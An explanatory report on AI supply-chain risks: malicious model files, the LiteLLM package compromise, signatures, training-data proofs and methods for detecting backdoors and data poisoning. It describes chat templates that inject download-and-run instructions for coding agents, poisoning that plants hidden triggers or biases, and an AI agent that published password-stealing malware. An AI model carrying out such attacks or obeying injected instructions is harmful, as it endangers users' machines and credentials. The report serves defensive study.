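People use these models heavily. On Ollama, another download site, huihui_ai's abliterated version of DeepSeek R1 has 672,800 downloads. The same account's abliterated Qwen3 comes in 74 variants, each a separate entry that even a user who trusts the publisher has to keep track of.

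The danger of abliterated models is that they get people used to trusting strangers' weights. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can't get one from the original developer, so there is no official copy to use instead. The five malicious GGUF models that a scan of Hugging Face found in November 2026 were all advertised as never refusing. There is no reason to think that most abliterated models contain backdoors, and their makers openly state the change they made.

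### Malicious code in and around model files

Malicious code consists of instructions that a user's computer or software carries out, and a scanner can look for it without running the model. A virus scanner can't find a learned backdoor this way, because there is no malicious code to match.

Some model file formats can carry code. Python's older "pickle" format stores a saved object as instructions for rebuilding it, so opening the file can run a command. At the end of February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 uploads to Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most seemed to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users, but Hugging Face had detected none of them, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg reposted. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs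 found models that gave an attacker a command line on the victim's machine, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

A newer format, safetensors, holds only weights and a description of them, and its loader rejects any file containing bytes that the description doesn't account for. But a repository can also contain other files. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake's description page copied OpenAI's almost exactly but added an instruction to run a loading script. On Windows the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that downloaded this program had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

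The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names following one of two automatically generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable estimate of the number of victims, and popularity counts like these are a poor safety check.

An AI agent ran a similar campaign on 24 November 2026. It published a fake Llama model whose files contained a password stealer, then apparently tested it on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on JFrog's investigation, adds that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no sign of real victims.

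The file from Mir2k turned up two days later, in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, or about one repository in 650,000. The models had 2,428 downloads between them, but the number of victims may be lower because one person can download a file several times. The scan's count covers only malicious GGUF files, so any other kinds of malware would add to it.

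These attackers used two hiding places. One was the chat template, a small program stored with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. In three of the models, the template checked the user's message for a common phrase and, if it was there, added an instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. The mechanism is a few lines of readable text in the template and doesn't involve the weights, though to the user it would look just like a backdoor, with a trigger and a payload.

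Mir2k also put a remote-control program in both of its models, in the space after the last weight, which the software that loads GGUF files does not read. On 26 November the account rewrote the templates so that the models would output a request for users to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who had inspected the templates a week earlier would have found nothing wrong, although the program was already in the files.

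Düzgün's free scanner finds both tricks and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights, so a learned backdoor would remain.

Ordinary scanners do not always catch malicious code either. Antivirus engines missed the second Mir2k file because the program in it was compressed, and Hugging Face gave no warning about one of the AI agent's later uploads. But once somebody knows where to look, a scanner can find this kind of code reliably and easily.

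### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also target the software around a model instead of the model itself. LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives applications a single interface to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Both versions contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attacker's server. The second also included a type of file that Python can run whenever it starts, even if the program doesn't use LiteLLM.

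PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They still spread widely because many companies' systems automatically install the newest version of a library several times a day. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that they reached over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. These figures come from a machine-written summary and don't show how many organisations the thieves later broke into.

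The attacker probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP had published a poisoned version of Trivy and altered 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs it in automated builds, as described in Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's developers believe that credentials stolen through Trivy let the attacker publish packages without going through the normal release process.

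Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were safe because the image pinned its libraries, meaning it named exact versions instead of accepting the latest. A version label alone gives weak protection, because the project's owner, or a thief with the owner's login, can attach the label to different code, as happened with Trivy.

The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who compared the packages with the source could have seen the difference. LiteLLM later made this comparison for 20 earlier PyPI releases and found them all clean. An outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the findings, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. Nobody can check a model against its training data in the same way, because the weights come from a long computation and look nothing like the data.

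Although the theft did not involve model weights, stolen cloud credentials could give a thief write access to a company's stored models, which an edit like Lazarus requires.

### No confirmed learned backdoor

Nobody has publicly confirmed a harmful learned backdoor in a deployed model. In the incidents above, the harm came from code or instructions outside the weights. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and the published evidence doesn't establish that training on the jailbreak prompts on GitHub caused DeepSeek R1's behaviour.

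The lack of recorded attacks using learned backdoors is decent evidence that they aren't common, but much weaker evidence that there have been none. Thieves who want passwords have simpler methods that already work, so one would expect few learned backdoors from ordinary criminals. A patient state would have more use for them and more reason to keep them secret. Network traffic and stolen accounts also expose malware, whereas a backdoor that has never been triggered leaves no such evidence. Detection tools are poor as well. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on deliberately poisoned language models and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

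### What a hash or a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A publisher posts the hash of a file, and the user computes it again after downloading. If the two hashes match, the user has the same file the publisher hashed.

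Comparing hashes can identify known malicious files as well as known good ones. After Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, looked up a model on Ollama and found that its hash was identical to that of one of the malicious files. Cornelißen could therefore identify the model without downloading it. Its page showed 173 downloads. But an attacker can get past a list of bad hashes by changing one byte of the file.

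A hash also covers only the file itself. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from a public text-sharing page, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing anything in the repository.

An attacker who takes over a download page can replace the posted hash along with the file. A digital signature is meant to prevent this. The publisher holds a private key $k$ and gives out a matching public key $K$. For a file $m$ with hash $H(m)$, the publisher computes

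$$s = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(m)\big)$$

and anyone with $K$ can check that $s$ belongs to that file. Without $k$, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered one.

Suppose a developer signs a model on Monday and a user checks four files on Wednesday:

| File | Signature check | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The signed model, trained on clean data | Passes | No |
| The signed model, trained on data with effective poison | Passes | Yes |
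| The signed model, after someone edited seven neurons on Tuesday | Fails | Yes |
| An honest compressed copy of the clean model | Fails | No |

A developer's signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was signed. It can reveal later tampering, but not whether the model was poisoned before signing. Nor can it cover the thousands of modified and compressed versions in circulation. Each new publisher would have to sign its own version, and users would have to decide whether to trust a pseudonym.

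The user also needs the right public key. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' archive of open-weight models with a signed catalogue of 33 files, 23 of them abliterated. All 33 matched the hashes of the originals on Hugging Face, and the catalogue's signature was valid. But the public key came from the same website as the catalogue, so someone who took over the site could replace both, and only a user who had saved the key earlier would notice. A valid signature also doesn't show that the catalogue is accurate, since four of the signed entries give a different licence from the one on the makers' own pages.

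Since the March attack, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images and advises users to take the public key from one fixed point in the project's history. This protects users if someone later replaces the public key, but not if someone steals the private key.

### Inventories and training records

A software bill of materials lists every component of a product, with versions and hashes. For an AI application, it would name the libraries, the model, the model's parent, the fine-tuning data and the compression tool. When a component is reported to be bad, the product's owner can search the list for it. Many companies affected by the LiteLLM attack had never chosen to install LiteLLM and got it as a dependency of another package. LiteLLM later published scripts that search old build logs for the two bad versions. Companies with a good inventory could have checked for them with a single lookup.

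An inventory of models depends on people declaring where their models came from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had to use machine learning to reconstruct family relationships between models, which suggests that public repositories are far from having such an inventory.

A training record goes further and documents how each version came from the one before. In its simplest form, the record for stage $i$ contains four hashes:

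$$\big(H(\theta_{i-1}),\; H(D_i),\; H(c_i),\; H(\theta_i)\big)$$

The hashes in each record stand for the starting weights, the training data, the code and the final weights. Whoever ran the stage signs the record. In the Qwen example, Alibaba's last record would end with the hash of the released model, and Huihui's would begin with the same hash. A gap in the chain would show that somebody had left out a step. If a web page later turned out to be poisoned, a developer who had kept the data could work out which models had been trained on that page.

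Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of this kind and consider them underdeveloped. They doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary work funded. The records also depend on developers' honesty, because a developer could train on one data set and record the hash of another.

### Proving what a model was trained on

Proving which data a model was trained on requires evidence from the training itself, because the finished weights aren't enough. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different data can lead to nearly the same weights, since a training step depends only on an average over a batch and many batches have almost the same average.

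Jia and colleagues proposed one method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples came in between. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts the log if the result is close enough:

$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \le \delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the saved copy and $\theta'$ is the verifier's result. The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different rounding errors on different hardware. It also makes cheating easier, and other researchers soon constructed false logs that passed.

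Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added another test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). It relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. The test works well against a developer whose training log lists data that was never used, because the model won't show this improvement on that data. It can't catch a developer who hides a backdoor by leaving examples out of the log, because a verifier can only test examples it has been given.

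Repeating parts of the training could still expose added data, but the odds depend on how the attacker distributes it. Suppose a verifier repeats 100 randomly chosen intervals from a log of 10,000. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 intervals, the chance of repeating at least one of those intervals is $1-(1-0.025)^{100}$, or about 92%. If the attacker packs them into 25 intervals, the chance falls to about 22%. Repeating a poisoned interval exposes the addition only if the poison shifts the weights by more than the tolerance, and one document in a large batch may not.

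A stricter approach is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data or the weights. This would suit companies and rival governments that want to keep both secret, but the proofs require a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a network with 10 million parameters. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was 1,300 times bigger, and pretraining takes many thousands of steps.

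All of these methods address a developer who lies about the data. They do not detect poisoned text that an attacker plants on the web and an honest developer collects. The developer declares that text as part of the data set, so the log is accurate and the proof succeeds. Somebody still has to find the poisoned examples in the data.

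## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A developer who holds the training data can search it directly for poisoned examples. Reading examples one at a time works badly because some poisoned ones, such as correctly labelled pictures and technical notes that state a rule, look ordinary. Many methods therefore train a model on the suspect data, then study how it represents each example.

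### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of the best-known methods of this kind. A backdoored network has learned to detect the trigger, so its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, should differ between clean and poisoned examples that share a label. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect data set.
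2. For each class, run every training example with that label through the network and record its activations in one of the later layers as a vector $r_i$.
3. Subtract the class average $\bar r$ from each vector.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
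6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The fourth step works because a group of outliers adds variance in its own direction. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poison, and the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples differ by a vector $\Delta$. The variance along $\Delta$ then contains an extra term,

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

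If this term is larger than the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$ within each group, $v$ will point roughly towards the poison. The rarer the poison, the further apart the two averages must be for this to happen. With 5% poison, they must be more than about 4.6 standard deviations apart. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which at 5% means a distance of at least about 11 standard deviations.

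They tested the method by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In most runs it removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. In the worst run they report, it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing, so the poison stands out because of the network's training.

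The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a guess of 250 leads it to delete 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean if the guess is right. These deletions did little harm to accuracy, but the method cannot show whether the data contained any poison, because it removes the same number of examples either way.

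*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a simpler way to use the activations. It takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class, compresses them to fewer dimensions and sorts them into two groups by similarity. Clean and poisoned examples should fall into different groups because a backdoored network labels a clean picture "bird" based on its bird-like features, but labels a poisoned picture of a plane "bird" based on plane-like features plus the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* points out that the sorting algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning, for instance by measuring how far apart the groups are.

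### When the poison does not stand apart

Both methods depend on the poisoned examples forming a separate group in the activations. In 2018, Tran and colleagues described their spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poison whose activations lay close to those of clean pictures. Each test class held 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. Although the researchers had told the algorithm which class to search, it found none of the poison for most pairs of classes and about half for one pair. Flagging 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, so the poison must usually have looked more typical of the class than the clean pictures did.

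Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned examples would be hard to find even if attackers made no effort to hide them. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture. The altered photographs are hard to tell from ordinary ones because their labels are correct and hats already appear in ImageNet. The original collection also contains a trigger that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make a model answer "tennis ball".

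A defence can detect poisoned examples only by assuming something about the attack or about clean data, and it fails when the assumption is false. Suppose an attacker adds hats to a thousand cat pictures in one data set, and a thousand cat owners happen to post the same pictures in another. The two data sets are identical, so any algorithm that sees only the data must label both as poisoned or both as clean, and it will be wrong about one of them.

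*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines natural trojans, which are backdoors that nobody planted. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of pictures containing their triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers.

This argument rules out a general-purpose detector that relies on the data alone, but a defender may have other information. A record of where each photograph came from, for example, could separate the attacker's hats from the cat owners'. A developer may also want to remove a dangerous weakness regardless of who caused it.

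Khaddaj and colleagues choose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when its training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. For a backdoor to work, performance on the attacker's labels has to rise from low to high as poison is added, so its strength must be large somewhere along the way. If some natural feature is stronger still, an attacker could use that one instead.

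To estimate these strengths, the team trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then searched for groups of examples that strongly supported one another. The table gives the share of pictures with the trigger that the retrained network classified correctly, for four of the eight attacks tested:

| Poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
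|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of data, wrong labels | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| 1.5%, correct labels | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Spectral signatures did far worse on mislabelled poison here than in Tran and colleagues' tests on the same pictures. The attacks were different, with 750 to 2,500 poisoned pictures instead of 250 or 500, and Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm. Results also varied between attacks of the same size, so a good score on one attack is weak evidence of how well the method will work on another. Against another attack with 1.5% mislabelled poison, spectral signatures raised accuracy to 78.2%.

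Training 100,000 networks is infeasible for large models. It was not always necessary even in these experiments, because an earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model on clean ones, did slightly better on all four attacks in the table. But on an attack with 10% correctly labelled poison, accuracy reached only 71.3% with Jin's method, compared with 84.7% with the strongest-feature method.

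### A filter that knows the attack

Text has no small set of classes to compare, so filters for language-model data usually look for unusual examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors on 5,040 ordinary examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, which read like normal questions and answers on the subject. Most set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.378 out of 1.

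Those detectors had no information about the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that had full information. Their poisoned fine-tuning data seemed designed to teach a model to answer briefly, but models trained on it developed a bias in favor of a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The filter was a language model acting as judge. The team told it the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the data, and showed it examples. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples. A less informed version of the judge flagged 7.8% of a clean comparison set, so flags at this rate are very little evidence of poisoning.

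The team then trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining data and asked it to name its favourites. After filtering by the informed judge, the model named the attacker's choice in an average of 52% of answers across four targets, compared with 57% after the team removed a random tenth of the data. When another model reworded every answer in the data, the figure fell to 39%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate was 63% after filtering with spectral signatures and 50% with activation clustering, compared with 60% after random removal. These two tests differed slightly from the methods described above because they used a separate text model's representations instead of activations from a network trained on the poison. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

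The judge did detect other attacks. Without any description of the attack, it caught every sample in a standard data set with a fixed trigger word. With a description, it caught every sample in two data sets from the research on inductive backdoors, including the individually harmless answers that fitted Hitler, and raised almost no false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne list inductive backdoors alongside Phantom Transfer among the attacks that no known technique detects. That seems right for a defender who doesn't know the theme, but one who does is much better placed to detect inductive backdoors than Phantom Transfer.

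In the main tests, every sample was poisoned. The strength of the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned samples: 2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A version with a trigger, which also got past the informed judge and survived the rewording, used 25,000 poisoned samples out of 50,000. A company that sells training data could manage that, but an outsider who slips in a few hundred samples probably couldn't. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern that the judge missed.

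### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples can still limit their effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. An added example enters only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

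Suppose 200 models look at a road sign, and 140 vote "stop", 40 "speed limit" and 20 something else. The attacker does best by turning "stop" votes into "speed limit" votes:

| Poisoned examples added | "Stop" | "Speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 40 |
| 49 | 91 | 89 |
| 50 | 90 | 90 |

No set of 49 poisoned examples can change the answer, however cleverly the attacker designs them. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the safe number is

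$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

A tie-breaking rule that favours the leader can raise the number of tolerated changes by one. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another. The guarantee also applies when the training data may already be poisoned. If suspect data produces a vote of 140 to 40, clean data would have given the same answer, provided that the attacker added no more than 49 examples.

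For a picture with a trigger on it, "the same answer" means the answer cleanly trained models would give to that picture. The method therefore protects against a backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on clean models, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, so it does not protect against the tennis ball.

The price is that each model sees only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got these results:

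| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples that half the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | Not defined, since accuracy is below half |

A single network trained on all the data reached about 92.7% accuracy in Tran and colleagues' experiments. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and 1,200 models trained on them still reached 95.9% accuracy. For half the test pictures, they withstood 448 poisoned training examples.

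Splitting the training data among models that vote is impractical for large language models. Protection against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree beforehand, because each document could corrupt a different model and the rest must still form a majority. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run 501 ways leaves about 519 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A developer with 100 trillion tokens could train 501 models of about 10 billion parameters instead of one of 5 trillion. Training all 501 at full size would cost 501 times as much and require 501 separate corpora of the original size, and nobody has that much data.

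Voting also suppresses rare knowledge. If no set of 250 documents can change an answer, the answer cannot depend on anything that appears in only 250 documents, and many true facts are that rare. Khaddaj and colleagues raise the same objection for images, where much of what a model needs to learn comes from a few examples.

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make voting realistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) split a set of human preferences among 20 copies of a one-billion-parameter model and had them vote on each token. An attacker who manipulated 10% of the set succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against the vote. Twenty models can guarantee safety only against fewer than ten poisoned examples, so the 3% figure was measured for one attack and isn't proven to hold for others.

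### Filtering web-scale corpora

Developers already discard most of what they collect from the web, but they filter for poor writing rather than poison. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with a poisoned comment survived one such set of filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference they consider insignificant. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most pages. They keep or discard whole documents, so a poisoned comment under a good article stays with the article. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions, but they have not tested these ideas.

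Filtering by topic works at a large scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of suspicious terms and a classifier to remove material on dangerous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. One version of the filter removed about 5% of documents in the last part of pretraining. The researchers knew which topic they wanted to remove, but a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no list of terms to start from. A filter also has very little to detect when the poison is written as ordinary prose, like that of Hu and colleagues.

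Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about ten million clean documents and 248 poisoned ones, or one poisoned document in every 40,000 flagged. Nobody could check them all by hand to learn who was behind the attack. But developers could delete them all unread, since they already discard far more than 1% of their data.

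Banerjee and Aarne doubt that even such a filter would be enough. They assume that about 287,000 tokens of poison must get through, in line with the result that 250 documents suffice for a simple backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9%, an attacker would need 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus. That is harder than the small percentage suggests, because the attacker has to get a thousand times as much text into the corpus as without the filter, or 250,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate for comments, that would mean posting on about 190 million web pages.

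Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost all the poison. But their results suggest that a less thorough filter would also help against harder payloads. In their single runs with a rare string as the trigger, a tenfold cut in poison almost eliminated the backdoor. A filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents should have roughly the same effect, unless the attacker posted ten times as many.

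All such calculations use a fixed success rate for the filter, but an attacker who can test documents against the filter will submit only those that pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

A filter can also look for groups of examples that share a pattern, since poisoned examples have to reinforce one another to have an effect. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for collections of captioned images, and doesn't need an estimate of how much poison they contain. It suppressed the attack in tests covering 19 attack configurations. However, it also removes harmless examples from clean collections, and attackers who design their poison to evade it remain a problem.

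Poisoned examples are much easier to find once someone has seen the backdoor work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) started from a prompt that set off a backdoor and compared the model's internal response to it with the influence of each fine-tuning example. In a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, it identified the poisoned ones with almost 100% precision, while several older tracing methods did poorly. A web corpus is far larger, and the method needs a prompt containing the trigger, which a developer who merely suspects poisoning doesn't have.

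## Searching a trained model for its trigger

A company that buys or downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, so it can't look for poisoned examples and can only run the model and read its weights. Guessing the trigger is impractical. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and fits in 625 places on a picture of a handwritten digit, which makes about 41 million candidates before counting colours or other shapes.

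### Working backwards from the payload

The payload is much easier to guess than the trigger, because an image classifier can only output one of its classes. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) treated each class in turn as the attacker's target and calculated the smallest pattern that would make the model assign every picture to that class. This approach, called trigger inversion, uses the same kind of algorithm that trains a model, but it adjusts the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

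Two sets of numbers describe a candidate trigger. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how far that colour replaces the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture $x$ with the candidate trigger on it becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

and for each suspected target class $y_t$ the algorithm solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

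where the average is over clean pictures that the buyer has. The first term falls as more of the altered pictures land in class $y_t$. The second penalises the size of the mask, and the software adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

Without the penalty on mask size, the search would succeed for every class and couldn't expose a backdoor. A classifier will label any picture "bird" if a photograph of a bird covers the whole picture, for example. If a backdoor's trigger works on nearly all pictures, the smallest pattern that produces the attacker's class can't be larger than the trigger. Producing any other class should take a much larger change, so the buyer looks for one class with an abnormally small mask.

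Suppose a model has ten classes, and the search produces masks of these sizes, in pixels:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 75 | 60 | 92 | 71 | 12 | 86 | 55 | 104 | 66 | 80 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 13 | 19 | 2 | 61 | 13 | 18 | 31 | 7 | 7 |

The median size is 73. The median of the distances in the bottom row, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 13. The anomaly index of a class with mask size $s$ is

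$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. For class 4 the index is $61/19.3$, or about 3.2. Wang and colleagues flag any class that scores above 2 and lies below the median, so class 4 is the suspected backdoor target. Class 7 scores 1.6 and its mask is unusually large, so it meets neither condition. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, class 4 would score only 2.3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

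An index above 2 doesn't establish that a model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that it does. If mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class's mask would have a 2.3% chance of being that far below the median size, so about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models the buyer tests.

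### What the search recovered

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four themselves, with a white square in the corner as the trigger, and got two from another research team. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked. The table compares the planted triggers with the recovered ones:

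| Model | Planted trigger, pixels | Recovered mask size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, other team's square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, other team's watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the planted trigger and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different, but it worked just as well and strongly activated the same neurons. So inversion can find a pattern that sets off the backdoor without finding the attacker's own trigger. This is enough to reject a model, but the recovered pattern may not help much in recognising the attacker's trigger in a photograph.

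The search took 14.6 seconds per class for the model that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total, and could take up to 17 days for the largest models. Most of that time went into refining patterns that were already roughly right. The team cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping the search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

### Triggers that the search misses

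Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, that it works on pictures of every class, and that most classes have no backdoor. An attacker can violate any of these assumptions. Even when they all hold, the search can settle on a poor pattern and miss a better one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that this has caused Neural Cleanse to miss the kind of patch trigger it was designed to find.

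Some triggers work on only one class, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs. To find one, a buyer may have to search every pair of original and target classes. For the model whose classes are 1,283 people, that means 1.6 million searches, or about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. K-Arm, a later method, works on one class at a time and keeps switching to whichever looks most promising. According to Reese and colleagues, it reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods, one of them Neural Cleanse.

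A trigger can also cover the whole picture, like a photo filter that gives everything a sepia tone. Its mask is then as large as possible, so a size penalty steers the search away from it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) also constrained the search in the model's activations, where even a filter may have a compact effect. Their method, FeatureRE, reached 93% detection accuracy across several kinds of attack.

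Text poses a different problem, because an algorithm can make a pixel slightly darker but can't make one word slightly more like another. PICCOLO, a method for text classifiers, gets round this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary:

$$e = \sum_i p_i\,e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents word $i$, and the search adjusts the weights $p_i$. The result is often a blend that corresponds to no real word, so PICCOLO takes the words with the largest weights and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. A related method, DBS, instead gradually forces the weight onto a single word.

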